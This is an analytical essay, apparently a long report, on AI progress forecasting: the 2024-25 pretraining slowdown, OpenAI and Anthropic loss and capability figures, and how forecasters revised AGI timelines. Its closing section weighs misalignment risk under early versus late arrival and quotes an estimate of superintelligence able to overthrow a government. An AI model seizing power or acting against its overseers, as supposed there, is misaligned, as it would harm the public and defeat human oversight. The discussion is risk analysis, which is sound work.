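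Adoption can also affect capabilities indirectly, because customers ultimately have to pay for the data centres. If they are slow to use AI, revenue will fall short, investors will provide less money, and compute growth will slow. So far, demand is growing fast. In the third quarter of 2026, sales at the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google grew by 39, 48 and 103 per cent, according to 王, and Microsoft had $677 billion in signed contracts for future services. How strongly such contracts support a claim of wide adoption depends on how many are with AI companies that rely on the same investors as the data centres.

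## Learning from the pretraining slowdown of 2024 and 2025

In late 2024, larger pretraining runs were reportedly improving models by less than AI companies had hoped, and some observers concluded that scaling had reached its limit. Yet AI improved faster over the following year than it had before. This episode is the best test so far of what happens to the argument when one of its trends appears to slow.

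### From o1 to GPT-5

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model. The company had used reinforcement learning to train it to work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that in mid-2023, more than a year before the release, his team got the first results that convinced them such training would scale.

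Reports of a slowdown in pretraining appeared in November 2024. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. In December, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, told a machine-learning conference that pretraining as people knew it would end. He said that computing power was still growing, but there was only one internet to train on.

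OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Andrej Karpathy, another of the company's co-founders, said its pretraining had used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4's. It had broader knowledge than earlier models, but much cheaper reasoning models did better at mathematics. In April OpenAI released the cheaper GPT-4.1 and announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API. The two models have almost the same score on Epoch AI's capability index, 137.5 and 137.6.

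That month Meta previewed its largest model, Llama 4 Behemoth, which it later delayed. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's engineers were struggling to improve it enough to justify a release. The delay is weaker evidence against scaling than it may seem, because Behemoth's estimated training compute was only about 2.5 times GPT-4's. Meta was also having trouble with smaller models. Its Llama 4 Maverick scored 133 on Epoch's index, while a version of DeepSeek-V3 released two weeks earlier, also without reasoning training, scored 137.

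OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, five months after GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5, but it scored 150, 12 points more than GPT-4.5.

### Training compute fell behind the trend

Aschenbrenner published his forecast in June 2024, before the slowdown. It combined three claims that the episode showed to be separate: training compute would keep growing, more pretraining would keep yielding gains, and models would keep becoming more capable.

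Aschenbrenner expected training compute to grow about 3.2-fold a year. At that rate, a leading model would have used roughly ten times GPT-4's compute in February 2025, when GPT-4.5 was released, and 16 times in August, when GPT-5 was released. If Karpathy's figure is right, GPT-4.5 was almost exactly on this trend, although the 2025 audit of Aschenbrenner's figures put it somewhat below. GPT-5 was clearly below the trend, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 were further below it. The compute forecast was therefore too high for several leading models, even though companies kept building the data centres that larger runs would need.

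### Pretraining still worked

For two years, outsiders could only guess whether pretraining had stopped working. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that companies use such figures to limit the pace of development. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that modern AI methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data.

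OpenAI's measure is log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After reading the first three words, a model assigns some probability to "chocolate" coming next. Researchers take the negative natural logarithm of that probability, do the same for every word fragment in the test text, and average the results. A log-perplexity of 0.91 means the model gives the correct next fragment a typical probability of e^(−0.91), or 40 per cent. At 0.76, that probability is 47 per cent.

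GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-4.5 reached 0.876 with ten times GPT-4's compute. Scaling laws always predicted small returns like this. With the exponent of 0.05 that OpenAI measured in 2020, ten times more compute removes 11 per cent of the removable loss. The drop from 0.91 to 0.876 fits that prediction if about a third of GPT-4's loss was removable. The comparison gives no reason to think the scaling law stopped holding, but it can't confirm the law either, because nobody has published the true share and better data or algorithms may have caused some of the drop.

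The losses of OpenAI's other models from those years barely changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2, from December 2025, was little better than GPT-4 at predicting text. He concludes that, except for GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from training after pretraining. Raschka reads the same graph as proof that pretraining never plateaued.

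Both can be right, because the graph plots loss against date. It shows how good OpenAI's chosen pretrained model was at each point, and OpenAI often chose one that was cheap to run. To find out whether the returns to pretraining fell, we would need to plot loss against training compute, which Raschka also asks for. GPT-4.5, the one large step visible in the public figures, did lower the loss.

Loss then began to fall much faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Anyone who concluded in 2025 that pretraining was exhausted was wrong, at least about OpenAI. But the estimate of the new rate rests on less than a year of models, and without compute figures we can't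 tell how much of the faster fall came from larger training runs.

The measurements have some weaknesses. OpenAI tests its models on a fairly small sample of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Newer models may also have trained on more code. Mowshowitz raises the possibility that the figures don't correct for a change, introduced with GPT-4o, in how OpenAI splits text into fragments. If each new fragment covered 5 per cent more text, a model as good as GPT-4 would have scored about 0.96 instead of 0.91. The flat stretch after GPT-4 could then hide some real improvement. Comparisons among GPT-4o and later models are safer.

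### Capability rose without lower loss

Those comparisons show how far capability had diverged from loss. In December 2026, Kaplan responded to OpenAI by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and comparing several models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's capability index. The table gives his figures, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports them.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
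|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | As above | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | As above | 140 |

(Each company measures loss with its own code, so the Claude losses aren't comparable with OpenAI's.)

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. Loss describes the model before reinforcement learning, so it can't reflect what the model learns afterwards. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) points out that a limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, because GPT-4.5 had the lower loss.

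The table also allows a rough estimate of how much pretraining progress reinforcement learning replaced. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by ten points. At that rate, matching o3 by pretraining alone would have required a loss of about 0.84. Loss was falling by 0.022 a year, so OpenAI would have needed nearly three years to get there from GPT-4o. It released o3 in April 2025, 11 months after GPT-4o. The estimate uses only two models, which also differed in their later training, so the true figure could easily be two or five years.

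The Claude models show that teaching models to reason at length produced only part of the gains. An update to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, informally called Claude 3.6 Sonnet, gained three points without that ability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had it, gained another seven. All three came out within about eight months. DeepSeek's models allow an even cleaner comparison because the company has published its methods. It built its reasoning model R1 from the same pretrained model as DeepSeek-V3. R1 came out less than a month after V3 and scored 6.6 points higher on Epoch's index.

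Over longer periods, the difference is large. Scores on Epoch AI's index have risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. GPT-4.5 scored 11 points more than GPT-4, which came out two years earlier, so it was almost exactly on the trend for models without reasoning. If the whole industry had stayed on that trend after September 2024, it would have reached Claude Fable 5's score of 162 in 2029 instead of June 2026.

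The date of the change is less certain than its size. In another analysis, Epoch AI dated a 90 per cent acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1-preview's release, and a smaller acceleration in METR's time horizons to October. The estimated date of a break in noisy data could easily be wrong by several months, so this doesn't rule out reasoning models as the cause. But the case for them rests more on comparisons between models with the same pretraining than on the timing. Lewis warns that both measures might share an artefact, which would make their agreement weaker evidence of a real acceleration.

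Pretraining still contributes to overall progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the losses of 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, then predicted each model's score on Epoch's index from its loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models as a group gained 13.3 points a year, so roughly half of the progress came from something other than lower loss. The results barely changed when Ivanov measured loss on web text instead of code, which weakens the objection to OpenAI's code-based test. Ivanov acknowledges that companies such as OpenAI may get a different share of their progress from pretraining.

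The verdict therefore differs for each of the three claims.

| Claim | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute keeps growing 3.2-fold a year | GPT-4.5 was near the trend; GPT-5 and most 2026 Claude models were below it | Failed for many leading models |
| More pretraining keeps paying off | Loss fell with GPT-4.5, and much faster in 2026, but other training gave cheaper gains in between | Held, though the return on compute is unpublished |
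| Models keep becoming more capable | Epoch's index rose by 14 points a year instead of 6 | Held, and progress sped up |

Measured growth in pretraining compute explains only part of AI progress, and probably the smaller part at OpenAI between 2023 and 2025. A forecast based on it alone would have underestimated progress, and so would a forecast that progress would stall because pretraining had stalled.

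### Did the argument survive?

On one reading, the argument passed a hard test. It depends on models continuing to improve, but not on which method improves them. When pretraining yielded smaller gains, companies turned to reinforcement learning, which they had ready before most people knew they would need it. Aschenbrenner had also described the change in advance. He argued in his essay that models could gain a great deal by learning to think for much longer before answering, and proposed reinforcement learning as one way to teach them. He deserves more credit for this than if he had pointed to the replacement afterwards, though he had worked at OpenAI until the spring of 2024 and may have known about the research.

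The opposing view is that the argument can't be falsified if any method can take the place of pretraining. Its defenders can claim confirmation whether pretraining keeps scaling or slows while something else speeds up, and if nothing has sped up yet, they can say the next method is on its way. The circularity in effective compute makes this easier, because researchers can count o1's 15.5-point lead over GPT-4o as a gain in algorithmic efficiency, which makes capability follow effective compute by definition.

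Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that companies usually find a replacement in time and that they usually don't. If the reader would have given the events of 2025 an 80 per cent chance under the first view and a 30 per cent chance under the second, those events should raise the probability of the first view from 50 to 73 per cent. But a reader who would have counted a stall as equally good support for the first view has learned nothing from the events and should stay at 50 per cent.

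The objection is right about the loosest form of the argument, but a claim about the rate of progress could have turned out false. When the reports of a slowdown appeared in November 2024, the best score on Epoch's index was about 137. A plateau would have left it there. At the old rate of 6 points a year, it would have reached about 143 by mid-December 2025. It actually reached 155. Epoch created the index later, so nobody could have set this exact test in advance, but forecasters could have set a similar one with the benchmarks of the time. A year with no progress, or with half the old rate, would have been strong evidence against a short timeline.

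The claim that survived is weaker than the original, though. Aschenbrenner had argued that companies would buy more compute, that this compute would lower loss as scaling laws predict, and that lower loss would make models more capable. Without the second step, what remains is largely the observation that capability has been rising quickly. That rise may well continue, but the scaling law no longer explains why it should do so at any particular rate.

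Defenders of the mechanism can reasonably reply that compute still drives progress and that companies merely use it differently. OpenAI reported that o1's scores rose steadily as it increased the compute for reinforcement learning, and said it used ten times as much for o3. But this reply implies that the fastest growth should be temporary. Suppose reinforcement learning starts as 1 per cent of the compute for a training run. Two tenfold increases bring it level with pretraining and only double the run's total compute. A third multiplies that total by a further 5.5. After that, reinforcement learning can't grow faster than the company's total training compute for long, and the limits on chips, power and money apply to it as well.

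The replacement may also improve a narrower set of abilities. Lower loss reflects better prediction of every kind of text in the test, whereas reinforcement learning works best on tasks a computer can check. The measures on which progress sped up mostly cover such tasks. WeirdML, the one measure that showed no clear speedup, is weak evidence either way, because Epoch AI had only about a year of its data from before reasoning models, too little to reliably detect a change. A forecaster who relies on the faster rate must therefore also assume that training on checkable tasks will produce the judgment that AI research requires. Good results on more mathematics tests would do little to support that assumption.

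### One speed-up or two

People who are careless about what caused an acceleration can also use it as evidence for two premises. After METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed since October 2025, the blogger nostalgebraist proposed a different cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress accelerated in 2024, while Anthropic's accelerated by a similar amount only in late 2025. Each company's pace therefore doubled once, and nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's doubling couldn't have come from the same move to large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later.

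If that is right, Anthropic's acceleration is a delayed effect of a new training method, and is little evidence about whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. The similar size of the two changes fits this explanation, but two companies are too few to establish a pattern. Anthropic had released a reasoning model by February 2025, well before its trend changed, so the explanation works only if Anthropic expanded this training long after first using it. METR's interviews and internal records are better evidence about the cause, although outsiders can't check the most important parts. Anthropic could help settle the question by publishing how much compute it used for reinforcement learning each month. A sharp rise just before October 2025 would support nostalgebraist's explanation, while steady growth would make METR's more likely.

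### Setting a test in advance

Anyone making the argument now can say what result would count against it. Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. If the leading models keep gaining 14 points a year, the best score should be about 176 in June 2027. At the old rate of 6 points, it would be about 168. A forecaster could commit to moving their predicted date for automated research later if the score is below 170, whatever new method companies have announced by then. Epoch would have to keep adding hard enough benchmarks, since a flat score on tests that models have nearly solved would mean little. The forecaster could set a separate condition for tasks that need judgment, such as whether METR's staff adopt any evaluations that a model has designed.

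Pachocki has made a prediction like this. overfeed.news reports that he links a log-perplexity of about 0.76 to the first groundbreaking results in mathematics, and expects "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.68 and 0.70. At the 2026 rate, OpenAI would get from 0.76 to 0.69 in a little over five months, so the test could come soon. But he doesn't specify the capabilities, so almost any impressive new result could count as a success. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph. To test Pachocki's prediction properly, someone would have to name a task, such as choosing a research direction that experts later judge worthwhile, before a model reaches 0.70, and count failure at that task as evidence against the prediction.

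## Judging how forecasters changed their dates from 2024 to 2026

Forecasters have changed their dates repeatedly since 2024, and both sides of the debate cite the changes as evidence. Critics call a later date a retreat, and people who already expected fast progress treat an earlier one as confirmation. A few questions help to show whether a revision deserves either description:

1. Are both figures medians, or is one of them the most likely year?
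2. Do they refer to the same milestone, under the same assumptions?
3. Did the forecaster say beforehand what evidence would change the date?
4. Could a reader have predicted which way the date would move?

The last question matters because a forecaster who expects to change a probability next month should change it now. If someone's dates keep moving in one direction, they were probably giving too little weight to something they already knew. Some delay is expected, though, because a forecast's median date moves later whenever the predicted event fails to happen. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI an 8 per cent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 per cent in 2027, 17 per cent in 2028 and 12 per cent in 2029. The median is about June 2029. If 2026 passes without AGI, the same forecast has a median of about October 2029. A delay of four months over that year is therefore normal, but a delay of a year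 or more needs another explanation.

### The AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project has an unusually well-documented record because it publishes its median forecasts and its reasons for changing them. In the table, AGI means AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The automated coder milestone covers only the coding part of AI research.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
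|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 | Published with *AI 2027* |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 | Slower progress than in the scenario, and a new model |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one had |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Time horizons were growing faster |
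| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods using coding uplift and revenue |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | Not stated | As above |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

Kokotajlo's forecast for a given milestone moved at least a year earlier in the autumn, even though his dates in the last few rows look similar. In August he gave November 2027 for an automated coder, and in November he gave 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, which is harder to build. Lifland's forecast moved further, because in August he didn't expect even an automated coder until January 2030.

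Forecasters chose later dates in 2025 for a mix of reasons. Kokotajlo thought that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario. Lifland changed his date in July because of corrections to the old model and evidence that AI had slowed some programmers down, and again in November because of early results from the new model. A change that comes from correcting a model isn't evidence that AI progress has slowed.

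The April 2026 revision is a better example of one based on evidence. The December model used the doubling time of METR's time horizons as an input, so anyone could have worked out beforehand that faster doubling would make its forecast dates earlier. But AI Futures Project attributes part of the change to Kokotajlo being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, which no reader could have checked in advance.

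The August dates explicitly assume no deliberate slowdown, unlike the earlier ones. AI Futures Project's documents had previously implied that the dates allowed for some slowdown, although some of the forecasters hadn't allowed for any. The project also concedes that its forecasters may have subconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views.

The August medians also don't show how uncertain the forecasts are. In the forecasts from Lifland and colleagues, Lifland gives an automated coder a 10 per cent chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10 per cent chance of arriving after October 2070. Kokotajlo's equivalent range is only January 2027 to April 2030. Their medians are about two years apart, but they disagree much more about how long an automated coder could take if the current approach fails.

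### A result with odds of under 4 per cent

In November, Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4 per cent chance even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one. They deserve credit for publishing a model that could fail so clearly and for reporting that it did.

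A result this surprising should make a forecaster doubt both the model and the measurement. Suppose METR had a 70 per cent chance of reporting what it did if the speed-up was at least 1.7, and a 10 per cent chance if it was smaller. A forecaster who had put the probability of a speed-up that large at 4 per cent should then raise it to about 23 per cent. To go much higher, they must either trust METR's figure more than this or admit that they never fully believed the 4 per cent. The second is reasonable, because the 4 per cent came from the model alone and the model's developers knew that it left things out.

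Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate from the new evidence when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. Extending the recent growth in research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending self-reported labour uplift gives mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's figures for how much research AI does gives late 2027. When they kept only the runs of their own model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median date was February 2027. This is the least convincing result, because it comes from combinations of inputs that were very unlikely under Kokotajlo's version of the model. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later.

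The forecasters published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and they warned of possible modelling errors. They also couldn't firmly conclude why the old model had been wrong. Until someone finds out, readers should be nearly as cautious about the new dates as the old ones.

### The press reports of a retreat

Several newspapers presented the December 2025 model as a retreat. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". In January 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* responded that some of the articles had wrongly implied that its forecasters were confident of 2027. Some compared the old most likely year with the new model's output, a different statistic. Several attributed to Kokotajlo a date that the project's website had calculated from Lifland's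 inputs.

The complaints are fair, but the forecasters had moved their dates later. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had moved back about two and a half years since April 2025, and Lifland's about three and a half. The project acknowledges that it hadn't reported its old medians very prominently. By the time *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028. Astral Codex Ten explained at the time that the team kept the scenario in 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought that year the most likely, and because changing it would have been annoying. It suggested reading the scenario as faster than about 80 per cent of the possibilities.

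### Grading *AI 2027*

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's early predictions with what happened in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They expressed each result as a pace, where 100 per cent means events are exactly on schedule. They put the overall pace at about 65 per cent in February and about 75 per cent by July.

| Measure | Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
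| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Company valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | OpenAI reached it by October 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | A published graph that contained an error | 66% of the graph's pace, or 104% of the pace of a corrected curve |

The overall figure depends heavily on how the forecasters combine the results. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58 to 66 per cent, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75 per cent, and the median prediction was at 84 per cent. This difference is about as large as the improvement from February to July. The August estimate of 70 to 90 per cent also left out some old predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, one of which was far off. Part of the apparent catch-up may therefore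 come from the change in method.

A critic quoted on Second Thoughts argues that the 65 per cent mostly reflects measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which are weak evidence of what AI can do in practice. The speed-up of AI research, which matters most to the argument, was only 17 per cent of the prediction, partly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. By November, however, this measure had gone from furthest behind to ahead of schedule. Lifland and colleagues calculate that a 1.7-fold speed-up is five months ahead of the scenario.

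Dividing a scenario's waiting time by the pace of progress relative to that scenario gives the new waiting time, and so the new date. In *AI 2027*, the takeoff runs through 2027, starting 21 months after publication and ending after 33. At 65 per cent of that pace, it would start after 32 months, in late 2027, and end after 51, in mid-2029. At 75 per cent, it would run from August 2027 to December 2028. At 17 per cent, it wouldn't start until 2035. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in training compute and staff to slow, so they adjusted the 65 per cent result to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

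A pace below 100 per cent also doesn't count against Kokotajlo's forecast, since his median was later than the scenario. If we take mid-2028 as his median and mid-2027 as the scenario's date, he expected a pace of about 69 per cent. Events went at almost exactly that pace, but he still moved his median to the end of 2030 before moving it earlier again. Lifland's median of 2031 implied a pace of 36 per cent, so by this measure progress was already faster than he expected when he moved his date later.

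### Other forecasters

In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. When Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks, she judged her software forecasts much too conservative. By November, GPT-6 Astra had reached about a working week, near the top of her range. Even a calibrated forecaster should see results that high about one time in five, so the miss was ordinary. It still supports moving forecast dates earlier, because she had chosen the measure and the range in advance.

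Ryan Greenblatt had also described a test beforehand. He thought models might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reported that they had not, although horizons were doubling every 135 days instead of the historical 210. This result should have moved dates later for anyone who had given the eight-hour case a good chance, and earlier for anyone who had expected the historical pace.

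Later in 2026, several people gave much earlier dates. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that he was speaking as a private citizen. He estimated a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He therefore thinks it more likely than not that this won't happen within a year. If the chance stayed at one in three each year, the median would be about 20 months away.

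Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. For a year and a half he had been one of the main people arguing that models are less useful because they can't learn the way people do. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. A forecaster can therefore accept much of the sceptics' case about today's models and still give an early date, if they think AI research can remove the limitations.

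Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, doesn't accept that last step. His median date for full automation is 2040. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that a software feedback loop will produce enormous progress within three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 per cent. Erdil's predictions for 2027 include AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. These predictions will help test his view of AI's general abilities, but they won't test the feedback loop.

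Large panels give later dates still. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The experts' median assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which they gave an 80 per cent chance, so it implies only about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050. The survey's milestone was also demanding, since it required AI to do nearly all non-physical work at a limited cost. The survey closed in May, months before METR's report on Anthropic.

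The panel's short-range forecasts were too slow. Experts expected the longest time horizon at 80 per cent success to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, but METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed. Still, a sceptic needn't change a distant date whenever AI beats a benchmark forecast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that some people give late dates because they consider benchmarks a poor guide to AGI. Those people should name other evidence that would change their minds, because otherwise no amount of progress could count against their view.

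### Whether the dates always recede

Critics sometimes say that AGI is always a few years away, and Kokotajlo's record in 2025 fits that criticism well. In January 2025 his median date for AGI was about two and a half years away, and a year later it was five years away.

The charge does not hold over a longer period. His median was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 (both estimated from other probabilities he gave) and 2027 by the end of 2022. It later moved out to 2030, but he and his colleagues now give AGI a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028, so his median is probably close to where it was four years ago. Lifland's median fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, rose to 2035 and has since fallen again.

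Lifland may have been reacting too slowly to evidence of fast progress, which is the opposite of the fault critics allege. He changed his forecast five times from 2021 to April 2025, each time to an earlier date. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction only one time in 16. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about the November revisions. He thinks many people should have changed their dates months before, when AI companies were already describing how fast they were going. He agrees with the direction of the revisions but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50 per cent.

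The heads of AI companies have more often been too early. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one success among five settled predictions. The failures include Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's that it would write 90 per cent of code by then. The sample is tiny and drawn from the most prominent claims. A forecaster who is right half the time would get at most one of five predictions right about 19 per cent of the time.

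Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares more groups over 18 months and finds that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What they predicted would take six months usually took six to 18. Nearly everyone else expected progress to be slower than it was. Todd forecast that AI would score 32 per cent on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

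The results for 2025 alone were more mixed. Forecasters expected the best model to score 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of that year, but it scored 81. However, they underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. All this is much better evidence about progress on specific tasks than about AGI. Todd also correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, so his record doesn't show that every kind of change has come early.

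### How independent the November revisions are

The number of people who changed their dates in November makes the case for early dates look stronger than it is. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the biggest single source of their change. Cotra calls it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years, but she works at METR and hadn't seen the redacted evidence either. In *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström writes that Christiano's interview gave him further reason to move his dates earlier.

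Forecasters also influence one another directly. Cotra thanks Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for their help or comments on her article. In February 2025, an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, who has since contributed to METR's work, persuaded Kokotajlo to move his forecast to a later date. Kokotajlo set his August 2025 median after a conversation with Greenblatt, and a year later he partly deferred to Greenblatt and Lifland on how fast coding uplift was doubling. It is sensible for experts to learn from one another, but an outsider should then treat their agreement as weaker evidence than if they had reached their forecasts independently.

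Forecasts with correlated errors count for less than the same number of independent forecasts, and a standard formula shows how much less. If n equally reliable forecasts have errors with a correlation of ρ, their average is about as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasts. Six forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to only 1.2 independent ones. Nobody has measured the correlation among these forecasters' errors, but it must be high where they rely on the same unpublished evidence.

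Some of the other evidence is more independent. Kinniment and colleagues also work at METR, but they tested public models, which outsiders can test too. Google DeepMind's October finding of no significant speed-up came from different data. An error in METR's estimate could make all the forecasts that depend on it wrong. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's progress were only 1.3 times as fast as before. If AI caused 80 per cent of that increase, its contribution would be a factor of about 1.24, barely more than the 1.2 that Lifland and colleagues considered for May. That would remove much of the reason for moving the dates in November.

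## Deciding whether an earlier date makes misalignment more likely

If superintelligence arrives in 2028 instead of 2040, any catastrophe it causes will come sooner. Whether a catastrophe is also more likely depends on conditional risk, the probability of catastrophe given that superintelligence arrives at a particular time. Anyone who argues that an earlier date is more dangerous needs a reason to think conditional risk is higher at that date, and graphs of compute or time horizons don't provide one.

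### An early arrival and a fast takeoff

Much of the worry about early dates is about the speed of change after AGI. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra argues that people who disagree about the risk now often expect AGI at about the same time, but disagree about how quickly it will then change the physical world. She imagines AI that automates all the intellectual work of scientists in mid-2028. People who accept that date could still disagree about what follows. Some expect the AI to become vastly superhuman and then produce centuries' worth of new technology within months. Others think AI must automate factories too, which would take years. Many sceptics expect research to speed up modestly or not at all.

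The effect of speed can look like an effect of the date. Suppose, for example, that the risk of misalignment is 50 per cent after a fast takeoff and 20 per cent after a slow one, whatever the year. If a takeoff in 2028 has an 80 per cent chance of being fast, and one in 2040 has a 30 per cent chance, then the risk is 44 per cent given a takeoff in 2028 and 29 per cent given one in 2040. The earlier date still indicates a higher risk, but only because a takeoff then is more likely to be fast.

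The earlier AI research is automated, the faster superintelligence will probably follow. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note comparing automated AI research in 2027, 2035 and 2045, gives two reasons. If each improvement in AI takes little effort, companies will automate research sooner and reach superintelligence sooner afterwards. Companies will also probably automate the fastest feedback loop, in software, before the slower ones in chip design and chip production, so a later superintelligence is more likely to have needed new chips and factories.

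For these reasons, the arrival date is evidence about how fast the takeoff would be, but postponing AI wouldn't necessarily slow the takeoff. If governments banned advanced AI for a decade while chips kept improving, and someone then broke the ban, superintelligence might also arrive in 2040, but the takeoff could be very fast.

### Why 2028 could be more dangerous

The simplest reason is that researchers would have twelve fewer years to work on alignment. Forethought notes that the effective altruism community, which has supplied much of the money and staff for AI safety, has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. At that rate, it would be 3 to 15 times as large in 2040 as in 2028.

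But a larger field doesn't guarantee progress. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) reports that despite considerable effort, researchers have made minimal progress on training AI to do well at work that people can't reliably judge. If the next twelve years went the same way, the risk would be high at either date. MIRI's Rob Bensinger takes roughly this view of any arrival within about 15 years.

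Several people who follow the field closely see little preparation for a very early arrival of superintelligence. Lifland and colleagues write that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. Mowshowitz has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027. *What’s the short timeline plan?*, a forum post by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, raised a similar concern about the lack of detailed public plans. These are opinions from people who already take the risk very seriously, and a company may have a plan it hasn't published.

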